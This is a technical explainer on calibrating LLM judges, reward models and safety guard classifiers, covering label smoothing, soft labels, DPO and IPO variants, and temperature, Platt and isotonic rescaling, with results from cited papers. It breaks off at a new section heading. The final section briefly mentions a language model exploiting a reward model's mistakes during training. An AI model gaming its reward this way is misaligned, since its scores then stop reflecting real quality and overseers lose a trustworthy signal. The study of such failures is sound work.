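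Developers can improve a judge's scores with little extra compute by using all the grade probabilities instead of only the most likely grade. Suppose a judge gives one answer an 8 with a probability of 60% and a 9 with 40%, and another answer an 8 with 60% and a 7 with 40%. Both get an 8 if the developer takes the most likely grade, but their mean grades are 8.4 and 7.6.

Wang and colleagues tested four judges and found that the mean grade was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, without reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all of Llama's gain came from ties. Its most likely grades tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean chose correctly on 69% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, the mean gained 19 points on the tied pairs, which adds 0.35 × 19, or 6.7, of the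 7.1 points overall.

A finer scale did not reduce ties between GPT-4o's most likely grades, which tied on 17% of pairs when it graded from 1 to 9 and on 20% when it graded from 1 to 99. Reasoning narrowed the distribution of grades, which made the mean less useful. With reasoning, the mean improved Llama's accuracy by only 3.1 points. These judges are older models, and newer ones may spread their probabilities differently.

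Taking the mean requires token probabilities. A developer who doesn't have them can instead ask for several grades and average those. On 500 of Landesberg's prompts, averaging five grades per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repeating the grading only for the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, gave 51.0% accuracy with fewer than half the calls.

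Pairwise judging, which shows the judge two answers and asks which is better, removes most ties. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced GPT-5's ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. When separate grades had tied but the reference had a preference, GPT-5 nearly always chose a side and was right 78.5% of the time. It could evidently tell many of these answers apart, but its written grades didn't show the difference.

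The advantage didn't carry over reliably to choosing among four answers. Landesberg's judges did worse when they compared every pair than when they graded each answer separately, and they used more than twice as many tokens. The share of the possible improvement fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and a larger analysis with incomplete comparisons favoured pairwise judging, by 51.3% to 20.7%. The judge's ability also matters. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better comparing answers directly, while smaller judges often did better grading them separately.

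## Can changes to labels and losses keep scores away from the extremes?

Training toward a target probability of 0.9 instead of 1 can keep scores away from the extremes, because the loss reaches its minimum at a finite logit and training stops raising the score once it gets there. Choosing the right target is harder. Using the same target for every example limits justified confidence as much as unjustified confidence, and it can make the ranking that a threshold relies on less clear.

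### The best logit under label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 with 1 − e and a target of 0 with e, where e is a small number that the developer picks. For an example with the label 1, the log loss becomes

−(1 − e) ln sigmoid(z) − e ln sigmoid(−z).

Its gradient with respect to the logit is sigmoid(z) − (1 − e), which is zero when

z = ln((1 − e)/e).

This best logit is 2.2 for e = 0.1, 2.9 for e = 0.05 and 4.6 for e = 0.01. Above it, the gradient changes sign and training lowers the logit.

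In a reward model, the margin d takes the place of z. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show that the smoothed loss then simplifies to

−ln sigmoid(d) + e × d,

which is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a charge of e for every unit of margin. With e = 0.1, the Bradley-Terry term pushes a margin of 0 upward with a gradient of 0.5, and the charge pulls it down with 0.1. At a margin of 2.2 the two cancel. At a margin of 5 the push has shrunk to 0.0067 and the pull wins. The model still learns from its mistakes, because for a pair it misranks by 5, smoothing only weakens the correction from 0.993 to 0.893.

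Some formulas give the correct label a target of 1 − e, while others spread e over all the labels, including the correct one. With two labels and e = 0.1, spreading e over both gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05, so the best logit is 2.9 instead of 2.2.

### How large should e be?

The annotators' error rate can justify a smoothed target. Suppose they pick the worse response in a fraction e of pairs, at random. If either response was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the response they chose is better with probability 1 − e. A smoothed target of 1 − e is then exactly right for someone who knows only the pair's label.

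A model that can't tell which labels are wrong doesn't need label smoothing. If 5% of labels are reversed, those errors already keep its logit at 2.9. Smoothing by another 0.05 corrects for the same errors twice. It lowers the average target from 0.95 to 0.905 and the logit to 2.3, which makes the model underconfident.

Smoothing is more useful when a model can memorise individual labels, but it doesn't prevent the memorising. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 pairs have reversed labels. If every margin has reached 2.9 in favour of the better response and e = 0.05, the correctly labelled pairs have no gradient, while each mislabelled pair has a gradient of 0.9, so the wrong labels supply the whole training signal. The model can still memorise them, but smoothing limits its confidence by stopping their margins at −2.9.

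John Platt's 1999 method for turning the scores of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, into probabilities derives e from the amount of data instead. With N positive examples, the target for a positive is

(N + 1)/(N + 2),

and the best logit is ln(N + 1), or 2.4 for ten examples and 6.9 for a thousand. Bayes' rule gives the same estimate after N positives in a row if all probabilities seemed equally likely at the start. Platt's e shrinks as the data grow. An annotator's error rate stays the same however many pairs they label.

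### Does smoothing improve reward models?

GRAM is a reward model that takes two responses together and outputs "A" or "B". It first trains to generate pairs of responses, without preference labels, then trains on labelled pairs. Wang and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter version with and without the first stage, using e = 0.1. The table gives percent accuracy on data like the training set, then on RewardBench.

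| | No smoothing | Ordinary smoothing | GRAM's smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first stage | 68.4 / 82.1 | 69.1 / 82.5 | 70.6 / 83.6 |
| Without it | 65.3 / 78.8 | 66.2 / 79.0 | 66.7 / 80.2 |

Ordinary smoothing added less than a point each time. The first test set has only 1,000 pairs, so chance alone could move a result by about 1.5 points, although all four differences are in the same direction. On a third benchmark, without the first stage, ordinary smoothing helped the 3-billion-parameter model and hurt the 8-billion-parameter model. GRAM's own version did better, gaining 1.4 to 2.2 points.

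Wang and colleagues don't explain how the two versions differ. The ordinary version may spread e over the whole vocabulary instead of just the two answer letters. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the wrong letter would then get a target below one in a million, and the optimal log-odds between the letters would be about 14 instead of 2.2. This smoothing would barely limit how extreme the verdict's probability becomes. A developer who fine-tunes a guard model to write "safe" or "unsafe" could run into the same problem.

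The best e also depended on the test. For the 8-billion-parameter GRAM, accuracy on familiar data peaked at 71.9% with e = 0.01, while accuracy on RewardBench peaked at 85.1% with e = 0.1. Larger values lowered both accuracies. All of these figures measure which response scores higher, not how extreme the scores were.

In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report a bigger but uneven effect for a reward model that recognises emotions in speech. With smoothing (e = 0.1), its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 66.8% on one test set, from 50.9% to 51.4% on another and from 64.4% to 72.8% on a third. The researchers introduced smoothing while fine-tuning the model on 10,000 annotated recordings, and it isn't clear that the unsmoothed model had the same fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from the recordings.

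### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a preference model that learned about harmlessness from a language model's judgments instead of people's. The language model read a conversation, two responses labeled "(A)" and "(B)", and a principle, such as choosing the less harmful response. The probabilities it gave to "(A)" and "(B)" became the preference model's training targets. When the language model answered directly, these soft targets worked much better than targets of 0 and 1. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

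When the feedback model reasoned first, it usually named its choice in the reasoning, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, as they do for guard models that reason. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities used as training targets. Clamping them to 20–80% improved results slightly, and clamping them to 40–60%, the range used in the main experiments, improved them further. Without clamping, the language model trained on these preferences learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers judged these effects qualitatively and did not report scores for each range.

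Clamping a model's own probability sets the gradient to zero outside the limits. Clamping the target is safer because the gradient is then zero only when the model matches the target. But nearly all the labels were beyond the limits, so they became exactly 0.4 or 0.6. That amounts to label smoothing with e = 0.4, and the best margin is 0.4.

The feedback model probably wasn't wrong 40% of the time, so clamping may not have helped by improving calibration. The same preference model also trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. If those had ordinary hard labels, each one produced a gradient of 0.5 at a margin of 0, while a clamped label produced only 0.1. The clamp may have helped by giving the AI labels less influence. Sampling several chains of reasoning for each label and averaging the results would have produced genuinely soft targets, but would have required more compute.

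### Labels that record disagreement

Soft labels can instead come from people's votes. In the necklace example, a single target of 0.7 gives the same average gradient as the 100 separate votes, and the best margin is 0.85. A pair on which 99 of 100 people agree gets a target of 0.99 and a best margin of 4.6. This avoids the main weakness of uniform smoothing, because it limits the margin most on pairs that people disagree about.

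Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, and developers discard this information. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the annotators for Llama 3 could rate a response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. For training, the developers merged the first two grades and dropped the pairs with the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, and then using 0.75 as the target for those pairs.

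The theory behind finer labels requires them to be right on average, though individual labels may be far off. Finer labels then have the same expected loss as yes-or-no labels but less random variation. Suppose 80% of people prefer a response. A yes-or-no label is 1 with a probability of 80% and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.16. If ties are allowed, the label can be 1 with a probability of 60% and 0.5 with a probability of 40%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

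To test this, Liu and colleagues derived coarser labels from a large reward model's probabilities, which they used in place of the population's. The table gives the accuracy of two small reward models on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Training labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
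| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

The gains from soft labels are much larger than those from uniform smoothing, but the experiment's design favours soft labels. The yes-or-no labels were drawn at random from fairly even probabilities, so perhaps a quarter of them went against the response that the large model favoured. Real annotators may also misjudge what share of people would agree with them, and the simulation leaves out this error.

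In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, which have a target of 0.5. With no ties, the Gemma model's log loss against the large model's probabilities was 6.48. The loss on a pair can't exceed the size of its margin by more than 0.69, so the margins must have averaged at least 5.8 in size. With 25% ties, the loss was 0.60, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 84.9%. The Llama model's loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33.

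Ties help keep scores away from the extremes because doubling all the rewards also doubles any small margin between tied responses, which raises the loss on those pairs.

When soft labels come from only a few votes, many of them are still 0 or 1. If all five annotators of a pair agree, the target is 1 and the best margin is infinite again. Applying Platt's formula to those votes gives a target of 6/7 and a best margin of 1.8.

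### Smoothed and bounded targets in preference optimisation

The same soft-label loss works for direct preference optimisation (DPO). With a target of 1 − e for the preferred response, the method is known as conservative DPO. Its best margin is finite, so the log-odds between the two responses should move from the reference model's by

ln((1 − e)/e)/τ.

For e = 0.1, the best margin is 2.2 when τ is 1 and 22 when τ is 0.1. The penalty strength τ therefore has an influence that it loses when the best margin is infinite.

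Robust DPO makes the same assumption about mislabelled pairs and corrects for them in the opposite direction. It subtracts part of the loss that the reversed label would have, so that the average over random mistakes equals the loss on clean labels. For a single pair, the result is

−ln sigmoid(d) − d × e/(1 − 2e).

With e = 0.1, the second term pushes the margin up with a constant gradient of 0.125. This may recover the right ranking from noisy labels, but it makes saturation worse. A label-noise setting in a training library could control either of the two methods, so it helps to check which one.

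Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who showed why the KL penalty fails when preferences are unanimous, propose replacing the log loss. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), minimises the squared difference between the movement in log-odds and a fixed target of 1/(2τ). The target is 0.5 when τ is 1 and 5 when τ is 0.1, the same as in conservative DPO with e = 0.38. Overshooting the target increases the loss as much as falling short by the same amount.

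If a share p of votes favours a response, the votes average out to a target of (p − 0.5)/τ. At τ = 0.1, a 70% majority gives a target of 2 and a unanimous vote gives 5. Going from 99% to 99.9% is a large step on the logit scale, but it raises the target only from 4.90 to 4.99.

In the toy problem where DPO always ended up choosing *a*, minimizing the IPO loss with τ = 1 gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% if the reference model picks each response a third of the time. With τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 96%, 3% and 0.1%. But when each pair has one label, IPO, like uniform smoothing, sets the same target for close calls and obvious choices.

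### Penalties on the rewards

Another approach leaves the labels alone and adds a penalty to the loss. Hong and colleagues, who traced over-optimisation to the spread of hidden states, propose one such penalty, called batch sum-to-zero regularisation. They add a small multiple of the square of each training batch's average reward to the Bradley-Terry loss.

This formula doesn't limit the margins. Rewards of 50 and −50 average to zero, so the penalty is zero even though the margin is 100. The penalty does stop all the rewards from drifting upward together, which keeps them in the range where bfloat16 numbers are closely spaced. However, the paper also gives a gradient proportional to each response's own reward, which matches a different penalty, on the average squared reward. That penalty would limit margins, to about 3.9 at the strongest setting. It isn't clear which version the experiments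 used.

With the strongest penalty, accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The effective rank of the hidden states on the training data rose from 23.3 to 33.5, close to its value on RM-Bench, so the model compressed its training data less. The penalty seems to trade accuracy on easy pairs for accuracy on hard ones, which is worthwhile only if the hard ones matter more.

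The Bayesian reward model that Hong and colleagues proposed in 2026 has a limit with a clearer meaning. It reads N example preferences before it compares two responses, and it gives each response two numbers. The difference between the first numbers sets the preference probability, as in a Bradley-Terry model, and the second numbers set how much evidence there is for that probability. Together they define a distribution over possible preference probabilities. The loss rewards agreement with the label and charges λ times the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. The best preference probability for one label is then

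(1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ).

With λ = 0.1, the best probability is 11/12, which is also Platt's target for ten positive examples. In the full method, the developer divides λ by N, the number of example preferences, so the best logit is 2.4 with one preference and 6.5 with 64. The KL term also restrains scores more strongly than label smoothing, whose pull never exceeds e. Near a probability of 1, the KL term's pull grows in inverse proportion to the distance from 1.

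Hong and colleagues tested whether the new model followed its examples by reversing a share of the example preferences and checking how often it sided with the reversed preference on new pairs. If 30% of the examples were reversed, it should do so 30% of the time. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model that read the same examples and 0.25 for the new model without the KL term. A fixed KL term cut the error to 0.14, and the version with λ/N cut it to 0.10, so the improvement came from the KL penalty rather than the extra outputs. However, the test measures only how well the model matches the mix of examples, and doesn't show that a preference probability of 0.99 is right 99% of the time. The model also needs many examples to be useful. Its accuracy on RM-Bench was 60.5% with one example and 70.8% with 64, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary reward model that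 needs none.

### What uniform smoothing costs

Using the same e for every label makes a model underconfident on clear cases. Llama Guard 3 gave the harmless question about Linux processes a 0.00004 probability of being unsafe. A guard trained with e = 0.01 should give it at least 0.01, which would mean that 10,000 in a million similar conversations are unsafe. A monitor for harms as rare as one in 10,000 needs logits around −9.2, but smoothing with e = 0.01 stops them at −4.6.

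Smoothing also squeezes together the scores near the limit. If a fraction q of similar prompts have the label "unsafe", the best output for a smoothed guard is

e + (1 − 2e) × q.

With e = 0.01, a prompt with q = 0.0001 should get a score of 0.0101, and one with q = 0.001 should get 0.0110. Smoothing shrinks the gap between their logits from 2.3 to 0.08. Storing logits instead of probabilities no longer helps, because the logits have saturated too. A developer who knows e can solve the formula for q, but an error of 0.001 in the guard's output would be larger than the difference between the two prompts' scores.

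The order survives in theory, since the formula always gives a higher output for a higher q, but small errors in the fitted scores can easily reverse two logits that are 0.08 apart. This may be part of why smoothing harms selective classification, where a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found this harm consistently across large-scale tasks and model architectures. Smoothed models were often more accurate, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

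They trace this to the gradient of the largest logit, which smoothing suppresses more when a prediction is likely to be correct. The two-label case shows how. When the model's favoured label is correct, smoothing adds a downward pull of e to its logit. When the favoured label is wrong, smoothing weakens the correction by e, which is the same as an upward push. If the favoured label is correct with probability c, the average pull is

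e × (2c − 1).

With e = 0.1, confidence falls by 0.098 for predictions that are right 99% of the time and by 0.02 for those that are right 60% of the time. The most reliable predictions lose the most confidence, so the gap in confidence between reliable and unreliable predictions narrows.

Label smoothing can hurt a guard with a strict limit on false alarms, because it crowds together the highest scores, and the guard's recall depends on their order. A smoothed guard could have a lower ECE than an unsmoothed one and still miss more harmful content at an FPR of 1%.

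### Restraining only unsupported confidence

One option is to vary how strongly each example's score is kept from the extremes, as labels based on disagreement do, but guard datasets seldom have enough votes per item for that. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) use a substitute that needs no extra annotators. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a single prompt, a long conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. A guard that is sure about one version of a case but unsure about the others is probably relying on the format.

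For each version, the loss compares the guard's confidence with the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions. It penalises the squared difference beyond a small tolerance, and more heavily when the confidence is above that average. If the guard gives one version 0.99 and the others average 0.70, the penalty pushes the 0.99 down. If all the versions are at 0.99, there is no penalty, so the guard can remain highly confident when it is consistent across versions.

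The resulting guard has 0.6 billion parameters. Pham and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks with agent logs or custom policies that it hadn't seen in training:

| | F1 with penalty | F1 without | ECE with penalty | ECE without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 66.4 | 66.0 | 7.9% | 26.4% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.8 | 66.8 | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| DynaBench | 74.9 | 74.8 | 5.9% | 25.4% |

The penalty improved calibration substantially and barely changed the verdicts. Average ECE was 7.9% with the penalty, compared with 18.5% with rescaling after training. On ordinary prompts and responses, the finished guard was about as well calibrated as the Qwen3Guard model it started from, so the improvement was on unfamiliar formats.

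It is less certain whether the penalty avoids the ranking problem. When the guard could pass doubtful cases to a reviewer, it kept 73% to 78% of cases with the penalty and 34% to 42% without it. But the version without the penalty had a higher F1 score on the cases it kept, and Pham and colleagues don't compare the two versions when they keep the same share of cases.

Like any squared error on probabilities, the penalty also weakens once a score has saturated. For a gap of 0.3, the gradient with respect to the logit is about 0.05 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.00006 at 0.9999, so the penalty works best early in training, before the guard's scores saturate.

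## What does rescaling scores after training repair?

Rescaling scores after training can make a model's probabilities match, on average, how often it is right. The most common method, temperature scaling, doesn't change any verdict or ranking, so a guard model that rates some harmless prompts as riskier than harmful ones will still do so.

### Dividing every logit by one constant

Temperature scaling divides each logit by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying the sigmoid:

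p = sigmoid(z/T).

A temperature above 1 moves probabilities toward 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves them toward 0 or 1. At a temperature of 1, a logit of 9 gives a probability of 0.9999. A temperature of 2.7 reduces the logit to 3.3 and the probability to 0.97, while a temperature of 9 reduces them to 1 and 0.73.

The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out from training. If every verdict had a logit of 9 or −9 and 80% of the verdicts were right, the best confidence would be 0.8. That is a logit of 1.39, so T would be 9/1.39, or 6.5. Real logits vary in size. If m is the logit in favour of the correct label, the best temperature satisfies

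Σ m × sigmoid(−m/T) = 0.

Correct verdicts (positive m) lower the temperature, while wrong verdicts (negative m) raise it, and the most confident mistakes raise it most.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this loss is convex in 1/T, so a simple search finds the best value. It also describes how the fit fails when the held-out set contains no mistakes. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches 0, and rescaling pushes every probability to 0 or 1. A guard that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples. Requiring T to be at least 1 keeps the rescaled scores from being more extreme than the originals.

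Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where it cut the ECE of one 100-class image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. They knew of no earlier use for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who fitted the same constant in 1958 to test whether forecasts varied too much or too little.

### Six language models before and after

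Hu fitted one temperature for each of the six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag, using half of the items, and measured ECE on the other half. The table shows averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
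| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and no verdict changed. With two labels, the verdict is "unsafe" when the logit z is above 0. Since T is positive, z/T is above 0 for exactly the same prompts, so rescaling can't change a verdict. Dividing by T and applying the sigmoid also keep the prompts in the same order, so ROC-AUC and recall at a fixed FPR stay the same.

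Changing the temperature can't fix false alarms, so Llama-3.1-8B still flags 85% of benign items after rescaling. Changing the model can fix such errors. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same model trained to reason, flagged only 16.5% of benign items, although it also missed more harmful ones.

### Rescaling needs the original logits

At a temperature of 9, a rescaled probability of 0.9 corresponds to a raw logit of 9 × ln 9, or 19.8. Float32 rounds the unscaled probability to 1 at a logit of about 17. A developer who stored only float32 probabilities can recover logits up to 16.6, which rescale to 0.86, and the next possible score is exactly 1. A threshold of 0.9 would then flag everything with a raw logit above about 17 instead of 19.8. In bfloat16, the rescaled scores jump from 0.65 to 1.

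A probability stored as 1 has an infinite logit, which software often replaces with a finite number. The package from *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) clips log-probabilities at about −90, so a true logit of 18 could enter the fit as 90. If that prediction was wrong, the inflated logit would push the temperature up much more than it should. Storing the log-probability of each label avoids the problem, and Mattei and Loureiro show that log-probabilities give the same result as the raw scores.

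### When the errors are all on one side

Dividing every logit by the same temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident only in its "unsafe" verdicts. Suppose half of a guard's verdicts are flags with a logit of 4, and the other half are passes with a logit of −4. If 60% of the flags and 98% of the passes are right, overall accuracy is 79%. The best temperature is then 3.0, which gives every verdict a confidence of 0.79. The ECE is now zero because average confidence equals average accuracy, but confidence is still 19 points too high for the flags and is now 19 points too low for the passes.

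Platt scaling adds a shift b to the correction:

p = sigmoid(az + b).

With a = 0.54 and b = −1.74, the flags get a probability of 0.60 and the passes get 0.02, which are both correct. The ranking stays the same as long as a is positive, but some verdicts change because a prompt now needs a raw logit above 3.2 for its probability to exceed 0.5. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes a verdict, so a developer who wants both probabilities to be correct has to accept some changed verdicts or use a nonlinear method.

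*Temporal Probability Calibration* (2020) points out that the input to Platt scaling should be a logit. Raw probabilities near 1 are too close together for any ordinary choice of a and b to separate them.

Beta calibration also allows the two ends of the scale to shrink by different amounts. Its corrected logit is

a ln p − b ln(1−p) + c.

With a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a logit of 10 becomes 5 and a logit of −10 becomes −2. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling on the logit.

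### Estimating the shift from a blank input

Contextual calibration estimates a shift without labelled data. The developer gives the guard a blank input, such as a single space, then divides each label's probability on a real input by the same label's probability on the blank. If the developer then rescales the results to add up to 1, this is the same as subtracting the blank's logit from the logit of every other input.

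Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models and found that it worked better than temperature scaling on prompts. Average ECE was lower for four of the six guards that can judge prompts. On the jailbreak prompts, the six guards' average ECE fell from 51% to 44%, compared with 49% for temperature scaling. But on responses, it made seven of the nine guards worse, while temperature scaling improved eight of them.

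The gain on prompts depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. Llama Guard 2 gives a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the correction adds 4.5 to the "unsafe" logit for every prompt, which makes the guard much more likely to flag prompts. Its ECE fell from 30.3% to 14.8% on the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, but rose from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is mostly harmless. For WildGuard, the shift is 5.3, enough to raise a 1% probability of "unsafe" to 67%, and its average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.

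A shift also does nothing to make extreme scores less extreme in general. Adding 4.5 to a logit of 15 gives 19.5.

### Isotonic regression and its ties

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula. It fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps that minimise the squared error on held-out data. Suppose ten prompts, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, have these labels, where 1 means harmful:

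0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

The method merges two adjacent groups whenever the higher-scoring one has a lower share of harmful prompts. The first two prompts get a probability of 0, the next three get 1/3, the next two get 1/2, and the last three get 1.

The method has therefore created ties and scores of exactly zero and one, even if the original scores were all different and moderate. If a harmless prompt later lands in the top step, its log loss is infinite. An operator also can't flag only the highest-scoring prompt, because it now shares its score with two others. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that, on the data used for fitting, the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, so the overall ranking, as measured by the area under the curve, can't get worse. But at strict thresholds, a tied group may contain too many harmless prompts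 for the operator to flag the group at all.

Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, address the false certainty by fitting the steps twice for each new case, once as if its label were 0 and once as if it were 1. For a new prompt that scores above all ten in the example, the two fits give 0.75 and 1. The gap is wide because three harmful prompts provide little evidence. If a single probability is needed, 0.8 minimizes the worst-case increase in log loss, and it is also Platt's smoothed target for three positive examples.

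Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) show in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* that calibration helps little when the ranking is poor. They trained a classifier to decide when a model that needs less compute could replace an accurate one, and set its threshold on held-out data to limit the share of bad replacements. The table gives their results on 35 datasets at one error tolerance.

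| Correction | ECE | Share sent to the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 18.4% | 44.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.1% | 42.1% |
| Beta calibration | 6.0% | 42.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.8% | 39.8% |

The best-calibrated scores sent the fewest inputs to the cheap model. With a perfect ranking, 74% would have gone there. The small drop under temperature scaling is odd, since a correction that preserves the order of the scores should lead to the same decisions. Uddin and colleagues attribute it to lower scores for borderline inputs, but that can't fully explain it unless the order changed too. That could have happened if the fitted slope was zero or negative on datasets where the classifier ranked no better than chance.

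### A constant fitted on the bulk of cases

The fitted temperature depends mostly on common cases and may be badly wrong for rare extreme scores. Suppose a guard makes 10,000 held-out verdicts. Of these, 9,900 have a logit of 5 or −5, and 80% of them are right. The other 100 have a logit of 20 or −20, and 95% of them are right. The best temperature is 3.64, and leaving out the 100 extreme verdicts would only change it to 3.61. After rescaling, the extreme verdicts have a confidence of 0.996, which implies one mistake in about 245, but the actual rate is one in 20. The ECE is still only about 0.2%.

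The correct adjustment may not be a straight line on the logit scale at all. Berta and colleagues show that if the logits of each class follow a bell curve, and the two curves have different widths, the correct log-odds are a quadratic function of the raw logit. For example, let unsafe prompts have a mean logit of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and safe prompts a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 4. If both are equally common, the correct log-odds are

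−0.094z² + 1.25z − 0.81.

A raw logit of 5 then gives 3.1, but a raw logit of 10 gives only 2.3, because the safe prompts' wider curve extends further into the extremes. No temperature can reverse the order of two scores like this. Berta and colleagues found that quadratic corrections also did better than linear ones in their experiments, but fitting the extra term requires data in the tail.

Rescaling can also remove justified confidence. Llama Guard 3 gave the question about killing a Linux process a 0.00004 probability of being unsafe. A temperature of 2.7 would raise that to 0.02, and a temperature of 9 to 0.25. Hu fitted those temperatures to other models, on benchmarks with many difficult items. A developer who fits a temperature on similar items and applies it to routine traffic could make the scores underconfident in the same way.

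### When the mix of inputs changes

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will face. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other benchmarks. Average ECE on prompts fell by at most 2.2 points, and for one guard it rose slightly. They then fitted new temperatures for three guards on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set:

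| ECE on WildGuardMix prompts | Original | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

Matching examples helped much more, but the remaining errors were still large. Liu and colleagues searched only temperatures up to 5, and five of Hu's six temperatures were higher, so the limit may have made some of these fits worse.

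A change in the base rate requires shifting every logit by a constant. If the share of harmful prompts falls from half to 1% and nothing else changes, every correct logit falls by ln 99, or 4.6. At a temperature of 9, a raw logit of 18 becomes 2, or a probability of 0.88. Subtracting 4.6 gives −2.6, or a probability of 0.07. A developer who knows the new base rate can make this adjustment without new labels, but must divide by the temperature first.

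### Where calibrated probabilities help

Calibrated probabilities let an operator set a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful prompt is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a prompt with probability p of being harmful is worth flagging when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. For a model with a temperature of 9, this threshold corresponds to a raw logit of −19.8. Applying the 0.1 threshold to the uncalibrated probabilities would put the cutoff at −2.2 and leave many prompts unflagged that are worth flagging. Rescaling can change verdicts at any fixed probability threshold except 0.5.

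Thresholds also need to reflect the base rate of harmful content. Hu compares six models by a weighted sum of their false alarms and misses, and finds that OLMo-2-7B scores best when harmful content is rare. If 1% of items are harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo gets 10.2% of items wrong and Qwen2.5-32B gets 18.5% wrong. But flagging nothing would get only 1% wrong. Both models' verdicts use a threshold suited to a balanced benchmark. Calibrated probabilities adjusted for the 1% base rate would rarely be high enough to justify a flag.

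Rescaling also puts different classifiers on the same scale. Suppose one classifier gives a prompt a logit of 9 and has a temperature of 9, while another gives it −3 and has a temperature of 1.5. Adding the raw logits gives 6, or a 99.8% probability of being unsafe. Adding the rescaled logits, 1 and −2, gives −1, or 27%. Adding logits is correct only if the classifiers make their mistakes independently and harmful and harmless prompts are equally common. Classifiers trained on similar data probably share many mistakes, so a developer would do better to fit a weight for each classifier's logit on held-out examples.

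When people review the doubtful cases, the benefit of rescaling depends on how those cases are chosen. If reviewers always take the least confident half, they see the same items with or without rescaling. If they take everything below 90% confidence, rescaling changes how many items they review. It also gives a better estimate of how many mistakes go unreviewed.

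## What happens when a language model is trained against a saturated reward?

Training slows or stops when a saturated reward gives all of a language model's answers nearly the same score. But saturation also limits what the model can gain by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Which effect is larger depends on where on the reward scale saturation begins, and on whether good answers still score higher than bad ones there. Rescaling the scores without changing their order affects training, because the model learns from the size of the gaps between rewards, even though it doesn't affect recall at a fixed false positive rate.

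### When every solution earns the same reward

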